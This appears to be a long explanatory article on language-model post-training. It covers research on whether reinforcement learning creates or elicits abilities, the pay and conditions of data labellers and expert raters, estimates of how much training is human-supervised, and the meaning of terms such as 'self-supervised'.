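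Their measurements also raise a doubt about the curriculum experiment. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model they tested solved 68.3% of the 120 problems within 256 attempts. The starting Qwen3-8B model in the experiment by Cai and colleagues solved only 23.3% of the 2024 problems and 12.2% of the 2025 ones. The two teams may have used different versions of the model, different prompts or different length limits. But if something in the set-up lowered the starting model's score, part of its later improvement could come from fixing that problem.

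### Disagreements about facts and about words

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) offers definitions that settle part of the dispute. They are based on what a model can produce in practice, with a stated number of attempts and amount of computation. Training elicits a capability if it makes behaviour within that range more reliable, and creates one if it brings new behaviour into the range. The limits are needed because a language model gives nearly every sequence of tokens some probability above zero. Without them, a base model would count as already able to produce almost any answer, and training could add almost none.

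The answer then depends on how many attempts are allowed. Suppose that a base model solves a problem once in a million attempts, that a right answer earns a reward of 1, and that β, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, is 0.1. Training that ideally balances the reward against the penalty makes the right answer about 22,000 times as probable relative to a wrong one, which raises the success rate to about 2%. The chance of solving the problem within 256 attempts rises from 0.03% to more than 99%. Given these same facts, someone who allows 256 attempts would say that training created the ability, while someone who allows ten million would say that training brought it out.

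Training may not reach that ideal solution, because the model has to happen to produce the right answer before a reward can reinforce it. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested this with two simple operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then 12134. Qu first taught small models one or both operations with supervised examples, and gave some of them examples of the operations combined. Qu then trained all the models with the same reinforcement learning on combined problems. The table shows the results for Qwen3-1.7B.

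| Supervised examples beforehand | Solved within 64 attempts, before | Solved within 64 attempts, after | Solved with 1 attempt, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both operations, never combined | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both operations, plus 100 combinations | 18.0% | 48.2% | 45.2% |
| Both operations, plus 300 combinations | 89.3% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Only moving the digit | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only moving the digit, plus 300 combinations | 3.3% | 37.6% | 17.2% |

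A model that had mastered both operations separately learned nothing from the rewards, because it never combined them successfully. With 100 examples of combinations, it succeeded often enough to learn, and reinforcement learning more than doubled the share of problems it could solve within 64 attempts. This counts as creation under Li and Liu's definition with a budget of 64 attempts. With 300 examples, the model could already solve most of the problems occasionally, and reinforcement learning mainly made it reliable.

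Reinforcement learning can work even when a model can solve very few of the training problems beforehand. Google's Gemma-3-1B also solved none of the test problems before reinforcement learning, but afterwards it solved 47.6% with a single attempt. Qu checked the records and found that it could solve 6 of the 2,000 training problems at the start.

These experiments used toy problems and models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, but they suggest how both views can be right. Yue and colleagues mostly tested problems that the base model could already solve occasionally, where rewarding correct answers can make existing solutions much more frequent but there are few new ones to find. Cai and colleagues used a teacher to create the first successes on problems where the model had none.

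Li and Liu also argue that the information in the training signal is what matters, and that it is a mistake to say that fine-tuning only imitates while reinforcement learning discovers. For example, in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on other kinds of reasoning. Fine-tuning on one correct solution per problem did worse than reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on about 138,000 attempts, as many as reinforcement learning had used, did about as well, and a careful mixture of sources did better. But 90% of that mixture came from the model that had already gone through reinforcement learning, so this doesn't show that fine-tuning could have replaced reinforcement learning from the start.

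### Changing what a model does with what it represents

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found that post-training can let less of a model's knowledge into its answers, although the word "eliciting" suggests it can only let in more. The study compared six base models with their post-trained versions. For each model, it used simple classifiers to read information from the internal states and checked the results against the model's own answers.

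One task was to judge whether a German text came from a person or an AI. The classifiers separated the two kinds of text well, so the information was present inside the models. The models' answers reflected little of this information, and the models often judged human texts more likely than AI texts to come from an AI. Post-training made the answers worse on average, lowering sensitivity by 0.34. Sensitivity is zero for guessing and rises as a judge separates two categories better.

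Another task was to judge whether statements were true, including negated ones such as "Antibiotics do not kill viruses." The classifiers could predict almost perfectly from every model whether these statements were true. Several base models still answered badly, and post-training corrected their answers.

These results mostly support the superficial alignment hypothesis, since the models' representations of the texts changed less than their answers did. But the change had more than superficial effects, and it wasn't confined to the last layers of the network. In the two models whose developers released versions from each stage, the drop in performance on the authorship task appeared during supervised fine-tuning.

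A small amount of training data can determine the direction of such a change. Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled judgements about news texts to a fine-tuning set. The model became better at recognizing AI-written newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but its judgements of chat messages were reversed.

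## The people who write, label and rate the data

A few thousand labelled examples can change how a model answers, so it matters who supplies them and under what conditions. For example, an assistant's reply that antibiotics don't help a cold may draw on a pharmacist's web page, a contractor's comparison of two of the model's answers, and a doctor's rubric for grading the reply. The pharmacist, unlike the contractor and the doctor, probably didn't know the work would be used to train a model.

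| Who contributes | What they do | What the model gets |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Write pages, books, posts and code, mostly for other readers | Text to predict |
| Labellers and moderators | Sort text, images or video into categories, such as violent or harmless | Labels, often for a separate filter |
| General raters | Write prompts, and compare or correct answers | Demonstrations and preference comparisons |
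| Paid experts | Write difficult tasks, model answers and rubrics | Problems to practise on and a way to score them |
| Users | Type questions, click a thumb, vote for an answer | Realistic prompts and a rough measure of approval |

Authors contribute by far the most text but have the least influence over what a model learns from it. Users have slightly more influence, because developers can turn their clicks into a reward, as OpenAI did with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a GPT-4o update it later withdrew. Users click in a second and without guidelines, whereas a paid rater may have several pages of them. The three groups in the middle of the table work for pay, which ranges from a few dollars a day to more than $85 an hour.

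### Labelling for ChatGPT's safety filter

The best-known case predates ChatGPT's release. In January 2023, *TIME* reported in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* that OpenAI had hired the outsourcing company Sama in late 2021 to label descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. The three contracts were worth about $200,000.

Workers in Nairobi read passages of 100 to more than 1,000 words and labelled each with the category of harmful content it belonged to. OpenAI used the labels to train a detector that could keep harmful text out of ChatGPT's answers and out of the training data for later models. These workers' judgements affected the language model only through the text that the detector removed.

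Sama disputed the workload and pay that *TIME* reported. Workers told *TIME* that they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or one every two to four minutes. Sama put the number at 70, or nearly eight minutes each. *TIME* calculated take-home pay of $1.32 to $2 an hour, while Sama said workers could earn $1.46 to $3.74 after tax. OpenAI was paying Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, but Sama said this also had to cover buildings, benefits, team leaders and quality checks.

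The four workers *TIME* interviewed said the material had harmed them mentally. OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early.

### Labellers and raters since then

Similar work continues in Kenya. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, describes how Michael Geoffrey Asia spent eight hours at a time watching pornography for a data labelling company and noting what happened in every frame. Labels like these could teach a model to recognize sexual content, though Koebler doesn't name the customer or the product.

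Asia then started a second job, posing as AI companions in chats with lonely people he believed were in the United States. Software assigned him a different persona for each conversation. After months of this he had insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder, and he eventually stopped working for AI companies.

Asia is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, a Kenyan organisation that wants better pay and benefits, mental health care and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements. Koebler reports that these workers often earn a few dollars a day and have repeatedly sued Sama over low pay and psychological harm. We can't tell from Asia's account alone how common his experience is, but Koebler met data labellers all over Nairobi, including an Uber driver.

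Much less was known about data workers in the United States until the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 of them and interviewed 15. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week, which would come to $22,620 a year. A quarter of the workers relied on public assistance, and 23% had health insurance from their employer.

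The hourly wage overstates what some of them earn. About two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. Someone with the median wage and hours who also waited eight hours a week without pay would average $11.76 per hour at the computer.

In the survey, more than half of the workers whose tasks came with an estimated completion time said it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% of all respondents said they were regularly given tasks they had not been adequately trained for. Raters who can't check an answer may judge it by its length or confident tone instead. Better conditions for raters would therefore probably improve the training signal, although the survey did not measure label quality.

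AWU-CWA and TechEquity conclude that American data workers face conditions similar to those in poorer countries. The comparison seems right for unpaid waiting, secrecy and the lack of mental health care, but not for pay, because $15 an hour is far more than a few dollars a day even after adjusting for the cost of living. The organisations also campaign for these workers, and 160 people may not be typical of a workforce whose size nobody has published.

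AI developers often respond to complaints about working conditions by saying that other companies employ the workers. In September 2025, *Wired* reported that more than 200 people who had worked on Google's AI products through a contractor, GlobalLogic, had lost their jobs during a dispute over pay and conditions. Google replied that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors employed them and were responsible for their working conditions. OpenAI had said much the same about its contractor Sama. When there are several companies between the rater and the developer, the company that writes the rating guidelines may have little to do with how long raters keep their jobs.

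### The move to paid experts

As models improved, ordinary raters became less useful for some work. Most people can tell whether a reply is polite, but few can find the error in a tax opinion or a proof. Developers have therefore turned to specialists. Mercor, founded in 2023 as a recruitment business, has grown faster than any other company supplying them.

The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from companies that make foundation models, the large general models that other products are built on. Mercor has told potential investors that its biggest customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

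A company that supplies data to OpenAI and Anthropic pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. The contractors, who judge models' answers, include lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers with doctorates. If the company paid that share throughout the first half of 2026, they received about $409 million.

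In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive describes a much larger workforce, with more than five million experts in the company's network "getting paid to train frontier AI models" (Foody, 2026). But $409 million divided among five million people is about $82 each for six months, so most of the network must be doing little or no paid work at any given time. In October 2025, Mercor put its contractors' average pay at more than $85 an hour. At $85 an hour, $409 million would pay for 4.8 million hours of work, the equivalent of about 4,600 people working full time over those six months. Many more than that probably worked part-time, but the number doing substantial work is likely closer to the thousands or tens of thousands than to five million.

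Mercor's AI Productivity Index, a benchmark introduced in 2025, illustrates what an expert does. The company recruited people with experience in investment banking, consulting, law and medicine, who wrote tasks based on their daily work and rubrics for grading a model's answers. The benchmark was a test rather than training data, but developers can use the same kind of task and rubric to reward a model during training.

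Suppose a doctor takes on such a job. She might proceed as follows:

1. She writes a case about a patient who takes a blood thinner, has had a cold for four days and asks for antibiotics.
2. She lists what a good answer must do and gives each item a weight: advise against antibiotics (5 points), name the symptoms that would need a doctor (3 points), and mention that some antibiotics interact with blood thinners (2 points).
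3. She tries the case on a current model and grades the answer. If the model gets full marks every time, she makes the case harder.
4. Another doctor checks the case and the rubric.

An AI judge can then grade any number of attempts. One that advises against antibiotics and mentions the interaction but leaves out the warning symptoms would score 7 out of 10. If the doctor spent three hours on the task at $85 an hour, she would earn $255, and the developer could use her rubric for thousands of attempts. That helps explain why developers will pay nearly six times the median wage in the American survey. (The comparison is rough, because Mercor's figure is an average from the company itself, and a few very well-paid specialists can raise an average a lot.)

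Unlike a rater choosing between two answers, the doctor also states her reasons and weights each one. If she forgets to mention the interaction, a model gets no reward for warning about it in any of those attempts.

Foody argues that demand for specialists will keep growing because no model has built-in knowledge of how professionals do a task or how a particular company does it. His argument is more convincing for company practices, which are rarely public, than for professional knowledge in general, much of which is in textbooks and on the web. Foody also runs a company that sells this expertise, and he made the argument while announcing $750 million in new funding at a $20 billion valuation.

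Mercor's forecasts suggest that contractors' share of its revenue will shrink. 茄子 reports that Mercor's gross margin, the part of revenue left after direct costs, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and that the company expects 56% by 2030. That would leave at most 44% of revenue for contractors, compared with about two-thirds now, although the total paid to them could still rise. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, which builds imitation business software for AI agents to practise on. Some researchers expect such environments to replace human feedback for some tasks, though Mercor says human experts remain irreplaceable in complex, high-risk fields such as law.

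Academic research has also moved towards expert annotators. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers on language processing. Between 2018–2021 and 2022–2025, the share of tasks done by crowdworkers fell from 46.7% to 25.0%, and the share done by people with specialist knowledge rose from 19.2% to 37.2%. The data come from research papers rather than commercial training projects, but they show the same change without relying on a company's account of its own market.

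### The dispute over monitoring on Outlier

Scale AI's platform Outlier offers both general and specialist work. Its independent contractors are paid by the task to write prompts, rank answers and correct models' output in subjects such as programming and physics. The privacy group noyb estimates that Outlier has more than 900,000 contributors, but neither this figure nor Mercor's five million measures how many are active.

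On October 27, 2026, noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI under the European Union's data protection law, on behalf of individual workers. Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, reports that noyb filed two with the Austrian authority and one each with those of France, Italy and the Netherlands. The complaints allege that Outlier runs advertising and analytics trackers while people work, puts them through repeated facial identity checks, and did not answer requests for their own data.

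The tracking allegation is the most detailed. A Dutch worker recorded the connections a browser made on May 22, 2026, and found trackers associated with LinkedIn, Google and several analytics companies, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). The French complaint alleges that one of the tools, Fullstory, logged cursor movements and typing. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* argues that this surveillance clearly violates workers' right to data protection, and that platforms make them more vulnerable by wrongly treating them as self-employed.

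Scale rejected the allegations the next day as "unfounded and inaccurate". It told Reuters that it discloses its practices, requires contributors' consent, and uses the tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately. It also said that contributors on some projects can switch on a separate tool that records their time and screen activity. No regulator has ruled on the complaints.

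Neither side fully answers the other. Identity checks may well prevent fraud, but that would not explain why an advertising network needs to know that someone is working on Outlier. A recording of one worker's connections can show that a browser contacted a tracker, but not what every contributor's browser sends or whether Scale had a lawful reason.

Consent is also harder to assess when someone's income depends on it. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*, from the newsletter Popular AI (2026), describes Scale's notice for the screen-recording tool, which takes an image about once a minute. Contributors can refuse, but then they can't do paid sessions on projects that require the tool. The notice also gives the company's legitimate interests, not consent, as the legal basis for recording screens, so agreeing to share a screen is not the same as giving legal consent. The notice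 covers only this tool, so it doesn't contradict what Scale said about its other practices.

A platform that sells human judgement has a reason to check how people work, because a contributor could submit a chatbot's ranking of the answers as their own. The customer would then be paying human rates for AI feedback. It is for the regulators to decide whether preventing this justifies the particular tools on Outlier.

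### What developers disclose

Research papers report more about their annotators than they used to. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that the share of annotation tasks for which a paper gave no information about pay fell from 62.5% in 2018–2021 to 36.7% in 2022–2025, though papers gave an actual figure for only 31.8% of the later tasks. Across both periods, papers nearly always reported how they had recruited annotators (90.4%), but they released the guidelines for only 34.1% of tasks and mentioned any training for 18.7%.

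Annotators may have been paid and trained even when a paper doesn't mention it. The researchers selected papers by searching for words related to annotation, so papers in general may report even less. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, extracted the details, and on a test set it agreed with the settled human labels slightly better than two people agreed with each other. The extraction cost about €3 per task, compared with about €88 for the human labels in the test set.

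In 2022, major conferences began using a checklist that asks authors about their data and annotators, but reporting improved more slowly afterwards than before. Papers also gave fewer details when people evaluated a model than when they built a dataset. Those details matter because a claim that people prefer one model to another depends on who those people were and what they were asked to judge.

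Commercial developers generally disclose less, as Chalkidis found for the models that came after InstructGPT. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published in May 2025, lists among the models' training sources the public web, data labelling services, paid contractors and users who agreed to share their data. In it, Anthropic says it uses only platforms that share its commitment to fair pay and safe working practices. The card doesn't give the number of workers, their countries or their pay, so readers can't check that commitment. They also can't tell whether a doctor ever assessed the models' medical answers.

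The workers could supply some of this information, but many have signed non-disclosure agreements. The Kenyan association and the American survey's organisers both object to them. Developers have legitimate secrets, such as unreleased models and test questions, but agreements that also stop workers from discussing their pay or rating instructions hide how human judgement influences the model.

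## How much of the training is supervised

Companies disclose little about their data workers, so the best evidence on how much of a model's training is supervised by people comes from the few developers who have published their training recipes. Even with a full recipe, the share can be close to zero or close to 100%, depending on whether one counts tokens, computing power, information, money or changes in behaviour. It also depends on whether one includes people whose judgements reached the model through another model.

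### Tokens and computing power

GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, according to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). To turn it into InstructGPT, OpenAI's labellers wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts. If each prompt and its answer had together filled the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 could process at once, they would have totalled 27 million tokens, less than 0.01% of the pretraining text.

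The share of computing power is larger. Ouyang and colleagues measure computing power in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at 10¹⁵ calculations a second. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Fine-tuning it on the demonstrations took 4.9, partly because the team went through them 16 times, and reinforcement learning took 60. Together, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took 1.8% as much computing power as pretraining.

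The reward model, not people, scored the answers during reinforcement learning. Training the reward model on people's rankings took only about 0.03 units, by the 2023 paper's estimate. That estimate assumes one text of 2,048 tokens per prompt, but even nine would have taken only about 0.25 units. So the steps that directly used people's answers and rankings took about 0.14% as much computing as pretraining.

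Post-training now takes a much larger share. Ettinger and colleagues report how many graphics processors they used for most stages of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Multiplying processors by days gives about 43,000 processor-days for the base model. The nine days of post-training took at most 9,200, the total if all 1,024 processors in the cluster were busy throughout. The team then ran reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 processors to make Olmo 3.1, adding 4,700. In total, post-training took between 14% and 32% as much computing as the base model, including trial runs.

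Most of the extra computing for Olmo 3.1 went into having the model attempt problems and checking the results automatically, so the difference doesn't mean people supervised it ten times as much as InstructGPT.

It is also getting harder to say where supervised training begins. *Instella* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model with 3 billion parameters that AMD trained on 4.07 trillion tokens of general text. Its preference data came to 0.76 billion tokens, or about 0.02% of that amount. But a second pretraining stage, of 58 billion tokens, included several collections of instructions with answers, among them the fine-tuning data for Tülu 3. The same examples therefore count as supervised fine-tuning for Tülu 3 and as pretraining for Instella.

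### At most 0.6 million bits

Information can be measured in bits, as with the prediction loss. A ranking of n answers without ties can come out in n! ways, so it carries at most log₂(n!) bits:

log₂(9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1) = log₂ 362,880 ≈ 18.5 bits

A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons but carries fewer than 36 bits, because some comparisons follow from others. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C.

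If InstructGPT's labellers had ranked nine answers for every one of their 33,000 prompts, the rankings would carry at most 0.61 million bits, about as much as a 76-kilobyte file. With four answers, the fewest they ranked, the limit would be 0.15 million. (Allowing ties raises the limit for nine answers to 22.8 bits, which hardly changes the comparison.)

The useful amount is probably much smaller, because labellers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. If each answer starts with an equal chance of being chosen, one labeller's choice gives only about 0.15 bits of information about another's. The scores the reward model gave during reinforcement learning added no human information, because it calculated them from what it had already learned.

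At a low estimate of one bit per token, the 300 billion tokens of pretraining text carry 300 billion bits of information, about half a million times as much as the rankings. Many of those bits are useless, though. A random serial number carries a lot of information because it is hard to predict, but it doesn't help a model answer questions.

### Why so few bits can change so much

Selecting a behaviour that a model can already produce takes little information. Suppose a base model could continue a question in 1,000 equally likely ways, only one of which is to answer it directly. Picking that one takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. The same choice then applies to questions on different subjects, such as antibiotics, tax and French grammar.

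Facts such as birthdays have to be learned one by one, because knowing one person's birthday doesn't help predict another's. Each birthday carries about 8.5 bits, so if the rankings contained nothing but birthdays, their 600,000 bits would cover about 70,000 people.

Real training is much less efficient than the 10-bit example, because it has to infer the intended behaviour from noisy choices and adjust billions of weights to produce it. But InstructGPT's behaviour spread well beyond its training examples, over 96% of which were in English. When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, it produced three more requests for stories. InstructGPT wrote the story in French. They picked this prompt to illustrate the point, and InstructGPT often replied in English to requests in other languages, so the behaviour spread imperfectly.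 Its knowledge of French must have come almost entirely from pretraining.

### Who wrote the examples in newer recipes

The number of examples has grown enormously since InstructGPT, but people now write few of the answers. The table compares InstructGPT with the smaller Olmo 3 Instruct model, which has 7 billion parameters, and with Rufus-Air, which Amazon researchers described in September 2026.

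| | InstructGPT | Olmo 3 Instruct | Rufus-Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 13,000, by labellers | About 2.2 million, mostly by models | 9.01 million, mostly by models |
| Preference data | Rankings for 33,000 prompts, by labellers | About 260,000 pairs, many built or judged by models | None used directly |
| Prompts with automatic checks | None | Most of about 105,000 | About 171,000 |
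| Prompts scored by a model | 31,000 | The rest of the 105,000 | About 91,000, some partly by automatic checks |

The Olmo 3 totals come from *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), which also lists GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 among the sources of the example answers. Tice and colleagues reproduce the counts for individual datasets, including 302,406 conversations from WildChat (a collection of real users' chats with OpenAI's models), 227,579 examples of using software tools, and 186,345 Python problems. A set labelled "Hardcoded", presumably answers that the developers fixed by hand, has 69 examples.

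Many of Olmo 3's preference pairs come from Delta Learning, a method that pairs an answer from a stronger model with one from a weaker model and treats the stronger model's answer as the better one, without using a judge. GPT models judged some of the other pairs.

In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open base model with 106 billion parameters, and commissioned no new human annotation. They took all their example answers from 17 public datasets. For reinforcement learning, they used automatic checks on 121,161 reasoning problems, 29,405 programming problems, about 14,000 prompts with constraints such as a word limit, and about 6,000 agent tasks. An existing reward model scored answers to another 75,815 prompts. AI judges scored answers to about 2,200 search questions and helped score 13,000 conversations.

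A prompt can produce many rewards. In the instruction-following stage, Rufus-Air made 16 attempts at each of 256 prompts per step for 90 steps, which gives about 369,000 scored answers. Examples also differ a lot in length. Mathematics makes up 12.7% of the model's example answers but 29.4% of the tokens it learned to predict, while general agent tasks make up 39.6% of the examples and 14.2% of the tokens.

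### Human input that arrives through other models

"No new human annotation" is accurate for Rufus-Air, but its training still depended on a great deal of human work. Its public datasets include people's conversations with chatbots, problems from mathematics olympiads and programming contests, and code changes that programmers submitted on GitHub. People also wrote the 75,815 prompts, which came from Anthropic's 2022 preference data. The Amazon researchers built the instruction-following prompts from a hand-written pool of constraints, and checked by hand for test problems that had leaked into the training data.

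The models that wrote the answers had also learned from people. DeepSeek-R1, which wrote many of the solutions, was trained with reward models for helpfulness and safety. Rufus-Air's reward model had learned from preferences that people and AI systems produced together.

A labeller's judgement can pass from one model to another through WildChat. For example, a labeller hired by OpenAI prefers a cautious answer, and a GPT model learns to be cautious. A user then asks that model about antibiotics, its cautious reply ends up in WildChat, and Ai2's Olmo 3 learns to imitate it. Nobody can say how much of Olmo 3's behaviour comes from such labellers, because the GPT model's reply also depends on its pretraining and on the user's question.

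Hardly any of Rufus-Air's post-training was supervised by people writing or judging answers specifically for it, but nearly all of it was supervised by humans if we also count everyone whose work helped train the models that wrote or judged its data. The first count is useful for estimating how much labour a new model needs, and the second for asking where its habits and values came from.

### What the money buys

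Human answers are by far the most expensive part of small-scale post-training. Wang and colleagues estimate that a human-written example costs $0.50 to $1 and a synthetic one about $0.001. At those prices, 2.2 million examples would cost $1.1 million to $2.2 million if people wrote them and about $2,200 if a model did. For comparison, all the computing for the original 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, including pretraining, would have cost about $2.75 million at market rates. Experts charge far more than $1 per example for difficult tasks, so leading companies can spend a lot on people even when the number of examples is small.

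In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) tested whether human or synthetic preference data is better value for money. They trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to give helpful answers and to summarize Reddit posts. Each model learned from preference pairs, first by imitating the preferred answers and then through DPO. The researchers priced a human comparison at $1.30 and a synthetic one at about $0.01 for helpfulness or about $0.02 for summaries. For helpfulness, $1,000 therefore bought 769 human comparisons or about 98,000 synthetic ones.

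For the synthetic data, a Tülu 3 model generated conversations and wrote two possible final answers to each. A Qwen model judged every pair 32 times, and the majority judgment became the label. Judging cost $1,053 of the $1,068 spent on the helpfulness set.

A third model then compared the trained models' answers with the preferred answers in existing human datasets. At every budget from $100 to $1,000, synthetic data did at least as well as human data. Most of the improvement came from the first few hundred dollars. After that, more synthetic data added little and sometimes made results worse. For example, Olmo 3's win rate for helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when the budget rose to $1,000.

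Human data kept improving the models but required a much larger budget than synthetic data. With $13,000 of human comparisons from NVIDIA's HelpSteer3, Llama and Qwen exceeded their best helpfulness results with synthetic data, but Olmo did not. On summaries, human data never matched synthetic data. Llama's summaries won 59% of the time with $13,000 of human data and 72% with synthetic data. Mixing the two didn't help, as Llama's win rate was only 52% to 56%.

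The source of the human data mattered a great deal. Training on comparisons that researchers had inferred from Reddit scores made all three models worse at helpfulness. A comment's score can reflect its humour or visibility as well as its helpfulness, and a forum comment doesn't read like an assistant's reply.

These results are good evidence that a small team with a few hundred dollars should start with synthetic data. They are weaker evidence that synthetic data is better, because a model also judged the final answers and may have the same biases as the models that produced the training data. Banerjee and colleagues found that the judging model agreed with two of the researchers on 72% and 76% of 50 helpfulness comparisons, while the two researchers agreed with each other on 80%. The generator was also small, and a stronger one might give better results.

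The price of a synthetic comparison also leaves out the human work behind the models that produced it. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that the generator's developers built on public datasets as well as synthetic data. A team that uses the generator pays about a cent per comparison because other people have already paid for that earlier work.

### The effect on behaviour

Post-training affects behaviour much more than its share of tokens or bits would suggest, but the size of the effect depends on the test. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* measures improvements by how much extra pretraining would achieve the same result. On three benchmarks, the smallest InstructGPT did better than the largest GPT-3, so its post-training helped as much as increasing pretraining more than 130-fold. On other tests of language ability, post-training brought little or no improvement.

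Rufus-Air allows a cleaner comparison because two other teams had post-trained the same base model. Chang and colleagues tested all three versions in the same way.

| Test | GLM-4.5-Air | INTELLECT-3 | Rufus-Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following precise instructions (IFBench) | 33.6 | 29.3 | 76.9 |
| Telecom customer service with tools (Tau2) | 32.7 | 40.8 | 93.0 |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA) | 73.9 | 72.4 | 75.6 |
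| Competition mathematics (AIME 2026) | 86.5 | 82.6 | 86.7 |

The choice of post-training changed instruction-following scores by more than 45 points and science scores by about 3, so models with the same pretraining can behave very differently as assistants. The small difference in science doesn't show that the base model could already answer the science questions reliably, since all three teams trained for reasoning.

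The number of training examples poorly predicts how much a model improves. Rufus-Air's reasoning stage used 121,161 problems and raised the science score by 5.3 points. The instruction-following stage used about 27,000 prompts and raised the score on a test of long conversations by 24.7 points. Points on different tests aren't equivalent, and the model started with much more room to improve at conversations.

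A few thousand carefully chosen human examples can still change a model noticeably. For *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026), seven experts spent about a year preparing answers in Arabic and English that reflect Islamic ethical and legal traditions. They produced about 2,800 examples by finding questions that existing models answered badly, then writing new answers, editing a model's answer or adapting other sources.

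In blind comparisons on 150 new questions, experts preferred the model trained with these examples in 51.3% of judgements and the version trained without them in 14.4%. Adding 5,400 preference pairs brought no statistically significant further gain. Scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same despite the experts' year of work.

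## What self-taught, unsupervised and autonomous mean for a language model

The words "self-taught", "unsupervised" and "autonomous" can each be accurate in a narrow technical sense but misleading in the everyday sense, like "no new human annotation" in the case of Rufus-Air.

### Where the terms come from

In *Self-taught Learning* (2007), Raina, Battle and colleagues used that name for a way of improving supervised learning with unlabelled data. Suppose a program has to tell two speakers apart but has only a few labelled recordings of each. It first processes many hours of unlabelled speech by other people, perhaps from the radio, and finds short sound patterns that it can combine to reproduce that speech. It then describes the labelled recordings in terms of these patterns, and an ordinary classifier learns from the descriptions and the labels.

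The unlabelled recordings don't have to include either speaker, so they are easy to collect. But people still choose the task and label the examples for it. The closest equivalent in a modern assistant is pretraining followed by supervised fine-tuning.

OpenAI's researchers used "unsupervised" somewhat differently when they introduced GPT-2. A developer who wanted a translation system would normally have collected sentences with their translations and trained a model on the pairs. As Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, pointed out, an instruction, an English sentence and its French translation can also form a single text. A model that predicts the whole text has this loss:

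loss(text) = loss(instruction) + loss(English) + loss(French, given the rest)

Ordinary training for translation counts only the last term. The best possible predictor of the whole text would minimize that term too, so in principle it would learn to translate without anyone marking which words were the translation. But in preliminary tests, learning this way was much slower than supervised training.

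Web pages contain such examples by accident. In one passage from GPT-2's training text, a speaker who hates the word "perfume" says it is somewhat better in French, as "parfum". GPT-2 matched or beat three of four comparison systems at answering questions about a document, without using the 127,000 training examples available for that test. "Unsupervised" in the paper's title means that GPT-2 was not trained on labelled examples prepared for these tasks, although people had written the demonstrations and Reddit users had picked the pages.

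Two years later, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and his colleague Ishan Misra argued against the word "unsupervised" in Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* (2021). They called it "ill-defined and misleading" because it suggests that the model gets no supervision, when it gets far more feedback than in standard supervised learning. A model gets one target from a 1,000-word article that someone has labeled as medical, but about 1,000 if it has to predict every word. They preferred to call the same kind of training "self-supervised", a term that would also describe GPT-2's pretraining.

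Neither term means "unsupervised" in the everyday sense, as when a child swims unsupervised. Developers can monitor a self-supervised training run continuously and stop it at any time.

### Four claims behind "self-taught"

Learning from human text doesn't by itself rule out calling a language model self-taught, since a self-taught pianist may also learn from other people's sheet music and recordings. But the pianist chose to learn the piano, found the material and decided when she had learned enough, whereas a language model makes none of those choices.

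Someone who calls a system self-taught may mean that nobody labelled the training targets, nobody chose the training material, nobody intended the system to learn the skill, or the system chose its own goals. One of these can be true of a system without the others being true.

| System | Did people label the targets? | Did people choose the material? | Did people intend the skill? | Who set the goal? |
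|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model in pretraining | Mostly not | Yes, by filtering and weighting text | In general, but not every skill | The developers |
| AlphaZero | No | They chose the game, and the program produced the moves | Yes | The developers, through the rules |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Yes, with known answers and tests | Yes, they chose the problems | Yes, but not every habit | The developers |
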